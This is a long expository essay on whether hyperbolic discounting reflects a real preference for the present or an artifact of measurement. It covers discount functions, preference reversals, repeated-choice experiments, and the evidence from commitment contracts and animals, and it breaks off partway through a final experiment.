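# Hyperbolic discounting: genuine preference or measurement artifact?

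## What hyperbolic discounting is and why its meaning is disputed

Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in how people choose between rewards that arrive at different times. A person may well choose 100 dollars now over 110 dollars tomorrow, but the same person may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. In both cases, waiting one more day brings ten more dollars. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economics and psychology of such choices, uses this example and cites experiments that found such reversals of preference in people and in pigeons.

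People ordinarily want money sooner, but how strongly they want it sooner depends on how far off both dates are. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need to receive in one month, one year or ten years to be just as happy as with 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20, 50 and 100 dollars. Frederick and colleagues calculate that these answers imply average discount rates of 345 percent a year over the month, 120 percent over the year and 19 percent over the decade. This pattern, in which measured impatience is high over short delays and falls as the delays lengthen, is called hyperbolic discounting. The term describes only the measurements, and economists and psychologists still disagree about what causes them.

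### Three discount functions

A discount function, D(t), is the weight a person gives to a reward t periods away, with a weight of 1 on anything that happens now. Multiply each reward by its weight, and the larger product is the predicted choice. Strictly, the weight applies to the usefulness or enjoyment of the reward, which economists call utility, and not to the dollars. The examples below treat the two as the same, a shortcut that causes trouble further on. Three forms dominate the literature:

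- Exponential: D(t) = delta^t, with delta a little below 1. Every period of delay takes off the same fraction.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. The discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt), so it starts high and falls.
- Beta-delta, or quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = beta × delta^t for every later period. Beta below 1 is present bias, an extra weight on what happens now, beyond ordinary discounting.

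Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential form in a short article in 1937. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, but the formula was simple and looked like compound interest, and economists adopted it almost at once. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the beta-delta model in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and David Laibson applied it to a single person's choices in 1997. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) recounts the model's history.

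A beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.99 a week can produce a preference reversal. This beta represents a strong present bias. *Temptation* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no present bias for money and an average beta between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort. With these values, a reward of 110 in four weeks is worth 0.8 × 0.99^4 × 110, or about 84.5, so a person prefers 100 now. If both rewards are delayed by another 26 weeks, the 100 is worth about 61.6 and the 110 about 65.1, so the person prefers the larger reward. The table compares this result with those of the other two functions.

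| Discount function (per week) | 100 now | 110 in 4 weeks | 100 in 26 weeks | 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, delta 0.99 | 100 | 105.7 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Exponential, delta 0.97 | 100 | 97.4 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Hyperbolic, k 0.05 | 100 | 91.7 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| Beta-delta, 0.8 and 0.99 | 100 | 84.5 | 61.6 | 65.1 |

The patient exponential chooser waits both times, and the impatient one takes the 100 both times. No value of delta produces a switch. When the sooner reward is s weeks away, the chooser compares 100 × delta^s with 110 × delta^(s+4). Dividing both by delta^s leaves 100 and 110 × delta^4, neither of which depends on s, so shifting the pair cannot change the ranking. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) also give the converse in *Measuring Time Preferences*: among discount functions that depend only on the length of the delay, the exponential is the only one under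 which people never revise their plans merely because time has passed.

In the beta-delta model, beta penalises only the 110 when the 100 is immediate, and penalises both rewards equally when neither is. The whole switch therefore happens between "now" and "next week". The hyperbolic chooser in the table changes gradually and is indifferent when the sooner reward is 20 weeks away. Someone whose preference switches between the two questions when answering both on the same day shows a static preference reversal. Observing a dynamic reversal requires asking again after the 26 weeks have passed. Frederick and colleagues note that a static reversal implies a dynamic one only if the discount function has not changed in the meantime.

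None of the three functions reproduces Thaler's medians with a single set of parameters. In the hyperbola, k must be 4 a year to fit the one-month answer, 2.3 to fit the one-year answer and about 0.57 to fit the ten-year answer. A beta-delta curve fitted to the first two answers makes 100 dollars in ten years worth less than a cent today. The functions roughly summarize the shape of the answers, but even a close fit would not explain why they have that shape.

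### How choices become a discount rate

Experimenters cannot observe a discount function directly, so they usually infer it from a price list, a series of choices in which one amount stays fixed and the other changes from row to row. In the version that Cohen and colleagues describe, the participant chooses between 10 dollars now and 11 tomorrow, then between 10 now and 12 tomorrow, and so on. A consistent participant switches to the later payment at some row. Someone who turns down the 11 and accepts the 12 needs between 10 and 20 percent more to wait a day.

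Converting a row in a choice list to an annual discount rate greatly magnifies small differences. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, includes a list of choices between 6 dollars in one week and an amount x now, with x rising from 3 dollars to 7. The annual rate is (6/x)^52 − 1, where x is the lowest amount at which the person prefers the immediate money. A person who first takes the money now at 5.75 dollars gets a rate of roughly 810 percent, while a person who first takes it one row earlier, at 5.50, gets about 9,100 percent. Compounding over 52 weeks produces this gap from a difference of 25 cents. A participant who never switches gets no rate.

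Separating beta from delta requires a second list with a front-end delay, an equal delay added to both payments so that neither is immediate. Under the beta-delta model, the list with an immediate payment yields a discount factor of beta × delta^d for a gap of d periods between payments, and the list with the front-end delay yields delta^d. Dividing the first by the second gives beta. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) derives beta and delta for each participant from two blocks of ten choices. It allows beta to exceed 1, because some people are more patient when one payment is immediate than when both are delayed.

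All of this arithmetic starts from the row where someone switched. Cohen and colleagues call the result a required rate of return and warn that it need not be a preference. It equals a discount rate on utility only if the person consumes the money on the day it arrives, on top of whatever she would have consumed anyway, and if each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. Suppose she is indifferent between 100 dollars this year and 200 next year. Her discount rate in dollars is 100 percent, but if 200 dollars is only 1.4 times as useful to her as 100, her rate in utility is about 40 percent. The list doesn't show her spending or how useful the second hundred would be to her.

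A participant's answers also don't show what she believes about the delayed payment. Frederick and colleagues criticize a 1989 study by Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil, which asked respondents to imagine arriving to collect money they had earned and learning that a "financially solid" public institute was "temporarily short of funds". Respondents then said how much they would want if they were paid later instead. Their answers implied discount rates of 9 to 60 percent a year. But the respondents had long experience of three-digit inflation, and doubts about the promise, the currency's falling value and a few similar considerations might fully account for those rates. Nor do the answers show inattention or error. A participant may skim the rows, tick the wrong box, or not notice that the interest on offer far exceeds anything a bank would pay.

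### Preference, mistake or artifact

A high discount rate that falls with delay can mean different things. It may reflect a preference, in which case the person understands the options, cares more about the present, and gets what she wants by taking the 100 now. Two observations support taking this possibility seriously. Frederick and colleagues point out that people who depart from exponential discounting do not generally regard this as an error, whereas many of the best-known anomalies in choices about risk violate rules that people think they should follow. Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" instead of "present bias" as a general name for the behaviour, because calling it a bias assumes that it is a mistake.

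It may also be a mistake by the chooser, who misjudges an interval, miscalculates the interest or fails to picture the later reward, and so gets less of what she wants. Or it may be an artifact of the measurement. In this case, the chooser takes the 100 because she doubts that the laboratory will pay next month, and the researcher mistakes her doubt for a steep discount rate, although she has no special preference for the present and has made no error.

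Mistake and artifact are easy to confuse because neither explanation treats the curve as a taste for immediacy. An artifact disappears once someone measures properly, and nobody needs help, but a mistake may go on costing people money in shops and banks. Evidence from outside the laboratory does not settle which explanation is right. Studies of appliance purchases, which Frederick and colleagues survey, compared purchase prices with running costs and found implied discount rates of 17 to 20 percent for air conditioners and 243 percent for electric water heaters. It is hard to believe that people care that much less about the future when they buy a water heater. If buyers did not know what an efficient model would save them, or could not work it out, they made a mistake that cost them money. But the efficient models may also have had drawbacks that the researchers did not count, such as poorer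 reliability, in which case part of the 243 percent is an artifact.

If one of the two choices is a mistake, it may be the patient plan rather than the later impatient act. Most discussions assume that the plan is what the person really wants and the impatient act is the lapse. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) offers a case where the reverse seems true, based on people's tendency to expect their future feelings to resemble their present ones (projection bias). A rested worker who underestimates how tired she will be signs up for too many hours, and when she later cuts them back, she may be correcting the error.

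This dispute matters for value learners, systems that infer what a person wants from that person's choices. They usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that such a system would infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit values smoking. They built a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting and tested it on a simulated person who ate at a donut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian cafe on one. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, whereas a learner that did not allow for such discounting inferred a preference for donuts. The correction helps if the donuts were a lapse, but it overrides the person if she really does put that much weight on the present. It has no basis if the evidence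 for hyperbolic discounting comes from money experiments that measured something else. Designers have to make some choice about discounting because, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes, anyone who infers a person's aims from behaviour must either assume a discount rate or fit one.

Several rival explanations account for the same choices. The most direct is that people give the present more weight than everything later, and that this is a real preference. Another involves the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of losing a promised reward before it arrives. A person who does not know that rate can sensibly discount long delays at a lower rate than short ones, even with no preference for immediacy. A related explanation is that people are drawn to the present because it is certain, and overreact to the first small doubt. Critics of money experiments argue that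 the answers reflect the interest rates people face elsewhere, their trust in the experimenter and the nuisance of collecting a payment later. Daniel Read proposed subadditive discounting, in which people discount more in total over a period when they judge it in parts than when they judge it whole, so short intervals produce higher discount rates whenever they start. Others attribute the pattern to perceived time. If a year feels less than twelve times as long as a month, someone who discounts at a constant rate in felt time will discount at a falling rate in calendar time. Finally, the curve may not describe any individual, because a group of people who each discount at their own constant rate has an average discount function whose rate falls with delay.

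## What a preference reversal does and does not show

Most of the evidence behind these explanations consists of static reversals, which appear in answers that people give on a single day. Economists have usually taken such answers to predict that a person will abandon a plan to wait once the sooner reward is available. Researchers cannot test that prediction in a one-day experiment. If they ask again later, a person may change her answer simply because she has learned something in the meantime.

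### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Suppose a person answers three questions, two of them on 1 January and one on 2 July, 26 weeks later.

| Name | Asked on | Sooner option | Later option |
|---|---|---|---|
| January choice | 1 January | 100 dollars on 1 January | 110 dollars on 29 January |
| July plan | 1 January | 100 dollars on 2 July | 110 dollars on 30 July |
| July choice | 2 July | 100 dollars on 2 July | 110 dollars on 30 July |

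*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) defines three properties, each comparing two of these answers. Let (x, t) stand for x dollars paid on day t.

- Stationarity: on any given day, a person ranks (x, t) against (y, u) just as she ranks (x, t + d) against (y, u + d). Shifting both dates equally changes nothing, so the January choice matches the July plan.
- Time invariance: she ranks (x, t) against (y, u) on day s just as she ranks (x, t + d) against (y, u + d) on day s + d. She treats the same delays alike whenever someone asks, so the January choice matches the July choice.
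- Time consistency: she ranks (x, t) against (y, u) the same way on day s and on any later day before the payments. The calendar dates stay fixed while time passes, so the July plan matches the July choice.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose stationarity and time invariance hold, and the July plan is to wait for the 110. Stationarity implies that she also waits in the January choice, and time invariance implies that she waits in the July choice. The July choice therefore matches the plan, as time consistency requires. The other two proofs work the same way, because two answers that both match a third must match each other.

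A one-day experiment covers only the January choice and the July plan, so it tests stationarity. A researcher who sees a difference between them and concludes that the person will abandon her plan in July is assuming that she will choose then as she did in January. The hyperbolic and beta-delta functions build in this assumption because they weight a reward only by how long after the choice it arrives.

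A person can easily show a preference reversal in a one-day experiment without ever going back on a plan. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) imagine a boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He takes 100 dollars now over 110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would come too late to buy her a present. He also prefers 110 in 30 weeks to 100 in 26, since both arrive after the birthday. In week 26 he will still want the 110. His preferences are not stationary, but he never goes back on a plan, and nobody would call him impulsive. Doubt about whether a promised payment will arrive can produce the same pair of choices. Conversely, someone might choose the 110 in both questions in January, then take the 100 in July because she is short of the rent. Researchers who had only her January answers would classify her as an exponential discounter.

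The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a standard for preferences, but stationarity has none. Any appeal stationarity seems to have comes from time consistency, which implies it if we also assume time invariance, a premise that looks harmless. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a mathematical treatment of rewards that arrive at uncertain dates, justifies its stationarity axiom this way. The boy with the birthday to plan for satisfies time consistency but has no reason to accept time invariance.

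### Experiments that ask twice

Halevy put all three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They answered in their regular weekly tutorials, so nobody had to make a special trip to collect a later payment. Using price lists, each student chose between 100 dollars and amounts from 99 to 110 dollars one week later. In one list the 100 dollars was immediate, and in another it was four weeks away. Four weeks later, the students chose again between 100 dollars that day and the same range of amounts a week later, and a coin toss decided whether the old or the new answer counted. In 2013 Halevy repeated the experiment over five weeks without telling the students that they would choose again, because the earlier group might have matched their two answers to hedge against the coin toss.

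Each student's three switching rows place her in one of five classes.

| Answers that match | Property that holds | 2010 (117 students) | 2013 (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 41 | 22 |
| First choice and later choice | Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| First choice and plan | Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Plan and later choice | Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | None | 24 | 16 |

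In 2010, 56 of the 117 students (48 percent) were time consistent. Counting a difference of one row as a match raises the figure to 60 percent, and Halevy summarizes the result as at least half. Of the 56 consistent students, 41 (about three-quarters) were also stationary. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences; under the looser count, it was 24 of 47, or about half. A one-day experiment would not have detected these students' inconsistency.

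A person with a fixed beta below 1 should be time invariant and more patient in the plan than in either immediate choice. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 fit that description. These counts probably understate present bias because they require an exact match, so a present-biased student who switches one row higher a month later falls into the last class. But the cruder count also gives the standard view little support. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 had become less patient than they had planned and 24 more patient, a split that Halevy could not distinguish from chance.

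Some of the 37 seem to have been short of cash. In 2010, 25 students took an immediate 100 dollars in every row of at least one list, turning down 10 percent more for waiting a week. Only 4 of these 25 were time invariant, and 18 were among the 37 who had become less patient. Someone who has run out of money in week four will take whatever is offered today, and will look present-biased when that choice is compared with her earlier plan. A shortage of cash cannot explain all the inconsistency, however, because 15 of the 53 stationary students who never showed this extreme impatience were still inconsistent.

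Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, found much the same in rural Nigeria, where borrowing is harder. They asked 240 people to divide vouchers between an earlier and a later date, and asked again two months later. Of the participants, 43.4 percent violated time consistency, but only 24.2 percent violated both time consistency and stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter would. In nearly half of this smaller group, one violation was towards the present and the other away from it. Participants who violated time consistency but not stationarity had less access to informal credit than the others and had lost more wealth between the two rounds.

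Two rounds cannot distinguish a steady drift in patience from random noise. Wiegand's dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (2026), reports an experiment with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway that surveyed students seven times over twelve weeks. The students chose between tickets in an earlier and a later draw for 300 dollars. Using the 79 students who answered every survey and ignoring the date of each answer, the researchers estimated a beta of 0.97, a small but statistically clear present bias. Within a single survey, making the earlier draw immediate lowered the discount factor by 0.001, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers held the date of the draw fixed and compared answers from different surveys, the discount factor fell by 0.006. The students had been growing less patient about every delay. The annual discount rate implied by an eight-week wait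 rose from 23 to 48 percent during the study, and failures of time invariance accounted for 72 percent of the inconsistency. The researchers suspect that the drift was specific to these students and that period, or came from repeating the task, which is a reason not to extrapolate it over years.

Such a drift can push the estimate of beta to either side of 1, even for people who give no extra weight to the present. Suppose two people both become less patient between January and July. The first has stationary preferences, so in January her plan for July is as patient as her choice for January. In July she chooses less patiently than she planned, and a researcher who asks her in both months will conclude that her beta is below 1. The second is time consistent, so his January plan for July already reflects the lower patience he will have in July. A researcher who asks him both questions in January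 will find him less patient about the July choice than about the January one, and will conclude that his beta is above 1.

Read and colleagues tested the forecast. On four consecutive Tuesdays, 128 people chose by email between pairs of payments a week apart, such as 20 pounds within a day or 21 pounds in a week. On the first Tuesday the familiar static pattern appeared, with 47 percent taking the smaller sum when it was immediate and 38 or 39 percent when it was further off. The group should then have shifted towards the smaller sums as the later pairs drew near, but changes of mind were almost evenly split, with 44 towards the sooner payment and 42 towards the later one. Time invariance failed instead, since the share taking an immediate payment fell from 47 percent on the first Tuesday to between 37 and 41 percent on the other three.

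In a second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a 20-dollar gift certificate in three weeks and a 21-dollar one in five. Three weeks later they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, between 20 dollars within the hour and 21 dollars in two weeks. Nineteen people switched to the sooner certificate and 20 to the later one. Some defenders of hyperbolic discounting replied that the participants had remembered their first answers and wanted to seem consistent. But many did change their answers, about equally in both directions, and people procrastinate even when they remember their earlier plans.

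Other experiments in which people chose twice had results that differed from this one's and from each other's. In a 1983 study by George Ainslie and Varda Haendel, patients in a substance abuse programme changed towards the sooner money 26 times and away from it 4 times. The patients may have given their first choices little thought, though, since those choices were not binding. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler found the reverse among business students in 2009, with 66 changes towards the later money and 29 towards the sooner. The most lopsided result came from a 1998 study in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and again on the day. Of the 75 changes, 70 were towards junk food.

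So the forecast often fails for money but holds up well for snacks. Present bias may be real but hard to detect with money, which makes effort experiments that ask people twice especially important. But a change of plan is weaker evidence of present bias than it seems, because people can change their minds for other reasons. When Read and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, one woman who had switched to the immediate certificate said she had remembered her husband's birthday. They also discuss a 1984 study of women who decided before labour to do without anaesthesia and then asked for it. Other researchers have often cited the study as a case of hyperbolic discounting, but almost all the women who changed their minds were having their first child and, unlike the others, didn't already know how much labour would hurt.

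### When the person learns something in between

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that a researcher can infer very little from a changed plan if the person may have received news between the two choices.

An employee has to clear either a storeroom this Friday or a garage the Friday after. She knows the garage will take 12 units of effort. She has not seen the storeroom, which will take 13 if the boxes are heavy (probability 0.7) and 6 if they are light. On Monday she expects the storeroom to take 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.9 units, so she plans to clear it. On Friday she opens the door, and if the boxes are heavy she puts the work off, because 13 is more than 12. Of 100 employees like her, all plan to work this Friday and about 70 postpone. They do not discount the future at all, they judged the chances correctly, and their plans and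 choices follow from the same preferences, even though postponing looks like procrastination.

If she has a beta of 0.8, her Monday plan is the same, because both jobs lie in the future and beta shrinks both costs equally. On Friday the garage counts for only 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, but she still postpones the storeroom if it costs 13 and clears it if it costs 6. She makes the same choices as the consistent employee in all of these situations, so observing them repeatedly would not reveal which of the two is present-biased.

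Strack and Taubinsky's 2021 working paper shows how people with time-consistent preferences could produce the reversal in the snack experiment, where about half chose the healthy snack a week ahead and about a fifth chose it on the day. Suppose that on one day in five a person has overeaten and prefers the healthy snack by 5 units, while on the other four days she prefers the unhealthy one by 1. If she doesn't yet know how she will feel, she should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know in advance and the rest do, about half will choose the healthy snack in advance and a fifth on the day, and everyone who switches will switch to the unhealthy snack. People who choose before they know how they will feel weigh how strong each possible preference would be, but the share choosing each snack on the day reflects only how often each preference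 occurs.

The general result concerns single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line, such as hours of work, and a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite on either side. Suppose a researcher knows her complete ranking in advance and exactly how often she has each ranking later. Strack and Taubinsky prove that these data contradict consistent preferences only if she ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the other way every time later. If she reverses 99 times in 100, the data still fit consistent preferences. This is because a ranking contains no information about how strongly she prefers one option to another, so the stakes in the one situation where she sticks to the plan could be high enough to outweigh all the others. Single-peakedness makes it possible for one set of stakes to do this for every pair of options at once. Strack and Taubinsky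 know of no experiment of this kind that contains such a total reversal.

Estimates of beta run into the same difficulty. Let a person split a fixed task between today and a later day, doing a share x today at a cost of a × x^g and the rest later at a cost of b × (1 − x)^g. Here a and b are how tiring work is on each day, and g, which is above 1, makes each extra bit of work harder than the last. When she chooses today, the best share satisfies

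(x / (1 − x))^(g − 1) = beta × b / a,

with expected values in place of a and b if she is unsure of them. A small x may mean that beta is low, or that today has turned out more tiring than she thought. Strack and Taubinsky take someone who plans to do half the work today and, when the day comes, does 45 percent on average. With g equal to 2 and independent surprises on the two days, beta comes out at 0.82. Under other assumptions about g and about what she learned and when, the same data imply values from 0.15 to 8.17.

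An explanation based on consistent preferences can fit the data and still be implausible. If 99 choices in 100 are reversed, such an explanation works only if the hundredth case matters more than the other 99 together. News does seem to play a large part in practice, though. Strack and Taubinsky cite an experiment by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger, who measured on two occasions how far people switched to less healthy food than they had planned. The correlation between the occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so passing circumstances or noise account for most of the switching. But Strack and Taubinsky concede that in most studies people switch towards immediate gratification, and they doubt that this is a coincidence. The storeroom example explains a one-sided pattern only because its rare, strong case happens to favour the patient plan, and it would be odd if that were true of snacks,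 films and chores alike.

We can tell the two employees apart by the prices they ask, though not by their choices. Suppose we ask each how much money, payable in a month, she would need to clear the storeroom. Suppose also that when the work and the payment are both in the future, one dollar makes up for one unit of effort. On Monday both ask for 10.90 dollars. On Friday the consistent employee asks for 13 dollars or 6, depending on the boxes, so her average is still 10.90. The present-biased employee now discounts the payment by beta relative to the immediate work, so she asks for 16.25 or 7.50, an average of 13.63. Dividing 10.90 by 13.63 gives her beta of 0.8. The method works only if the news about the boxes does not also change what the later money is worth to her. That is plausible for a few dollars next month, but much less so for a large sum paid to someone who may run short of cash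 before then. Some of the effort experiments collect prices of this kind.

Even a gap in prices can come from mistaken beliefs instead of present bias, because Strack and Taubinsky assume that a consistent person knows the true chances. Suppose the employee has no present bias but is an optimist, and on Monday puts the probability of heavy boxes at 0.4 instead of 0.7. She then asks for 8.80 dollars on Monday and an average of 10.90 dollars on Friday, and a researcher using the formula will report a beta of 0.81. To tell her apart from someone who does put more weight on the present, the researcher would also have to ask on Monday how heavy she expects the boxes to be.

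## The view that present bias is a real preference

When people choose snacks, films or chores in advance and then choose again when the time comes, most of those who change their minds switch to whatever is more pleasant now. Many economists and psychologists think this happens because people give more weight to immediate rewards and costs than to later ones, even when they know all the facts and have calculated correctly. They treat present bias as part of what a person wants when she chooses, though most of them also think that acting on it is usually a mistake.

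### Plans that people do not keep

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person will carry out the best plan she can make today if her tastes and resources turn out just as she predicted. He showed that she will generally depart from the plan unless she discounts exponentially.

A person who has noticed her own present bias can bind her later self by removing the tempting option or attaching a penalty to it. Otherwise, she can choose the best plan among those she will keep. Strotz bound himself in a small way by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest he gave up.

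The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes the same conflict as one between motives that dominate at different times. The wish for a drink is strongest when the drink is near, and the wish to be sober is stronger before and after. In his view, people can settle the conflict without outside help by bargaining with their later selves. Someone who sees today's choice as a precedent has more at stake than today's drink. Suppose she discounts hyperbolically, with a k of 1 a day, and chooses between 60 now and 100 tomorrow. The 100 is worth only 50 to her now, so she takes the 60. Now suppose she faces the same choice every three days and believes she will choose the same way the next three times as she does today. The four smaller rewards are worth a total of 89.6 to her now, and the four larger ones 91.6, so she waits. Thinking this way would not change an exponential discounter's choice, because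 she ranks every pair in the series the same way.

David Laibson used the beta-delta model to argue that ordinary households already commit themselves to saving by keeping much of their wealth in houses and pension accounts, which are slow to turn into cash. Easier credit may have lowered saving by weakening that commitment.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin asked in 1999 how much it matters whether people foresee their own present bias. In one of their examples, a student must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that evening's film. The films get better each week, so missing them costs 3, 5, 8 and 13. A student without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. A student who has a beta of 0.5 but does not know it compares a cost of 3 now with 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 next week, and puts the report off, sure that she will write it then. She reasons the same way on the next two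 Saturdays and misses the best film. A student who knows her beta is 0.5 knows that on the third Saturday she would wait for the fourth. On the second Saturday she therefore compares 5 with 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, and writes the report. She foresees this on the first Saturday and still puts the work off, because 2.5 is less than 3.

The unaware student has a false belief about what she will do, which anyone would call an error. The aware student has no false beliefs, but she incurs a cost of 5 when she could have incurred 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin count this as a loss because they judge her by the preferences she has before any of the Saturdays arrive, when beta shrinks all four costs equally. Most people who hold the view reason that she disagrees with the impatient choice at every moment except when she makes it.

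Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person in conflict with herself over time, and compared her successive selves to brothers who take turns controlling an estate. He thought that if she is many people, the principle that consumers should get what they choose has no meaning, because it gives no way to choose among her selves. He suggested trusting her decisions about dates at least a couple of years away.

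### Pigeons that bind themselves

Some of the earliest experimental evidence came from pigeons, in a study George Ainslie published in 1974. A pigeon could peck a red key for a little food at once, or leave the key alone and get more food a few seconds later. Most of the birds pecked the red key on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie also gave them a key of another colour, which lit up earlier and kept the red key from appearing if they pecked it. Three of the ten birds pecked this key consistently, but they did not peck it when it had no effect on the red key. If pigeons can bind themselves against a later impulse, the conflict between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one hardly depends on ideas about thrift or on calculating interest.

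Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden argued in 2013 that tasks of this kind may not measure discounting. Animals make many choices in a row, and experimenters usually add a longer pause after the smaller reward so that every trial lasts equally long. An animal that took the pause into account would always wait for the larger reward, because that brings more food per hour. The researchers found that monkeys greatly underestimated the pauses. Making the pauses more conspicuous led the monkeys to choose the larger reward more often.

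An error like this is enough to produce a hyperbola. Suppose an animal tries to get as much food per second as it can, but acts as if a pause of only c seconds followed every reward. It then values an amount A after t seconds at A/(t + c), which ranks options exactly as a hyperbolic discount function does when k is 1/c. If c is 1 and the choice is between 2 units of food now and 4 units in three seconds, the rates are 2 and 1, so the animal takes the 2. Ten seconds earlier, the rates are 2/11 and 4/14, so it prefers the 4 and would peck a key that ruled out the smaller reward. The three pigeons could have behaved as they did without caring any less about later food.

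A taste for immediate food gives an animal no reason to wait more often when the pause after the food is easier to notice. A defender of the discounting account could still call the animal short-sighted, in the ordinary sense, for overlooking what comes after its next meal. The criticism of the animal experiments does not carry over easily to people, who in most experiments choose between two dates and have no next trial to hurry towards. Blanchard and colleagues themselves concluded that the human and animal tasks measure unrelated mental processes. If they are right, experiments on pigeons and monkeys cannot show whether people are present-biased.

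### The argument from commitment

The human counterpart of the pigeons' early key is a person who pays to lose an option. The argument from such cases has four steps:

1. A person who expects to choose later as she would choose now never pays to remove an option, because she can simply ignore it.
2. Some people do pay to remove options, or accept penalties that bring them nothing in return.
3. These people therefore expect to choose differently later.
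4. They do not expect to have a good reason for the change, or they would want to keep the option.

So some people foresee a reversal that they do not want. This seems to be evidence of present bias that changed plans alone could not provide. The employee who may find heavy boxes in the storeroom wants to stay free to postpone the job, and only her present-biased colleague has a reason to give up that freedom.

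Several field experiments support the second step. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that paid no extra interest and locked their money until a date or an amount they chose, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among all clients offered the account than in a control group. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers in India set themselves a daily target. Workers who missed the target earned half the usual piece rate, and those who reached it earned the usual rate, so a target could never raise their pay for a given amount of work. They still chose such targets 36 percent of the time. Frank Schilbach (2019) gave rickshaw drivers in Chennai a choice between guaranteed money and money they would get only if they were sober,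 and between 31 and 55 percent chose the conditional payment.

People are more reluctant to risk their own money. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* describes an account that Xavier Giné and colleagues offered to smokers. It returned their deposits after six months only if they passed a nicotine test, and about one in nine smokers accepted the offer.

If the argument is right, people who bind themselves should also show present bias in other ways. Carrera, Royer and colleagues found in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019) that the evidence for this is mixed. In the Philippine study, women whose answers about money showed a present bias were more likely to open the account, but their answers about rice and ice cream did not predict whether they opened it, and neither kind of answer predicted whether men did. Among the Indian workers, the link appeared only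 after they had tried the contracts repeatedly.

People can have other reasons for giving up options. A saver may want to keep her money from relatives, and a worker may want to please an employer. Someone who never goes back on a plan to avoid cake, but hates having to resist it, also has reason to keep it out of the house. In the laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people could bind themselves to wait or work for a larger reward. A wish to boost their own motivation fit their choices better than a fear of weak will did. Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies of commitment contracts, of which only 17 mention explanations of this sort.

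People who foresee a reversal may still misjudge how strong it will be. *When Commitment Fails* reports on another Philippine savings account, in which clients chose their own instalments and their own penalty for missing them. Fifty-five percent defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalty too low. John explains this with a model in which demand for commitment rises with naivety, because naive people underestimate how large a penalty they need. If the model is right, signing a contract indicates that people have some self-knowledge but is a poor measure of how much they have.

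### Temptation favours commitment, uncertainty favours flexibility

Strotz wondered why people do not commit themselves more often, and suggested that they are unsure what they will want or be able to do. This uncertainty gives them a reason to keep their options open. Suppose a gym visit brings a woman 8 dollars' worth of later health, and the effort costs her anything from 0 to 10 dollars, with every value equally likely. In advance, she wants to go whenever the effort will cost less than 8 dollars. If she has a beta of 0.8, she goes only when it costs less than 0.8 × 8 = 6.40 dollars. She goes on 64 percent of days, gives in to temptation on 16 percent, and has good reason to stay at home on the other 20 percent.

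A contract that forced her to go every day would gain her an average of 80 cents on days of temptation and cost her an average of a dollar on days when she should have stayed at home. Averaged over all days, she would gain 12.8 cents and lose 20, so if she knows all this she will refuse the contract. If the effort never cost more than 8 dollars, the contract could only help her. Refusing to commit is thus weak evidence against present bias, and paying for flexibility shows that a person expects new information, not that she is free of temptation.

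Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, looked for choice reversals in a setting where present bias could not cause them. Students in Bologna had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise at one of three sessions, held two weeks apart, and received 30 euros at the end regardless of the session. Anyone who only discounts the future, with or without a present bias, should put the noise off as long as possible, stick to that plan and pay nothing for the chance to revise it.

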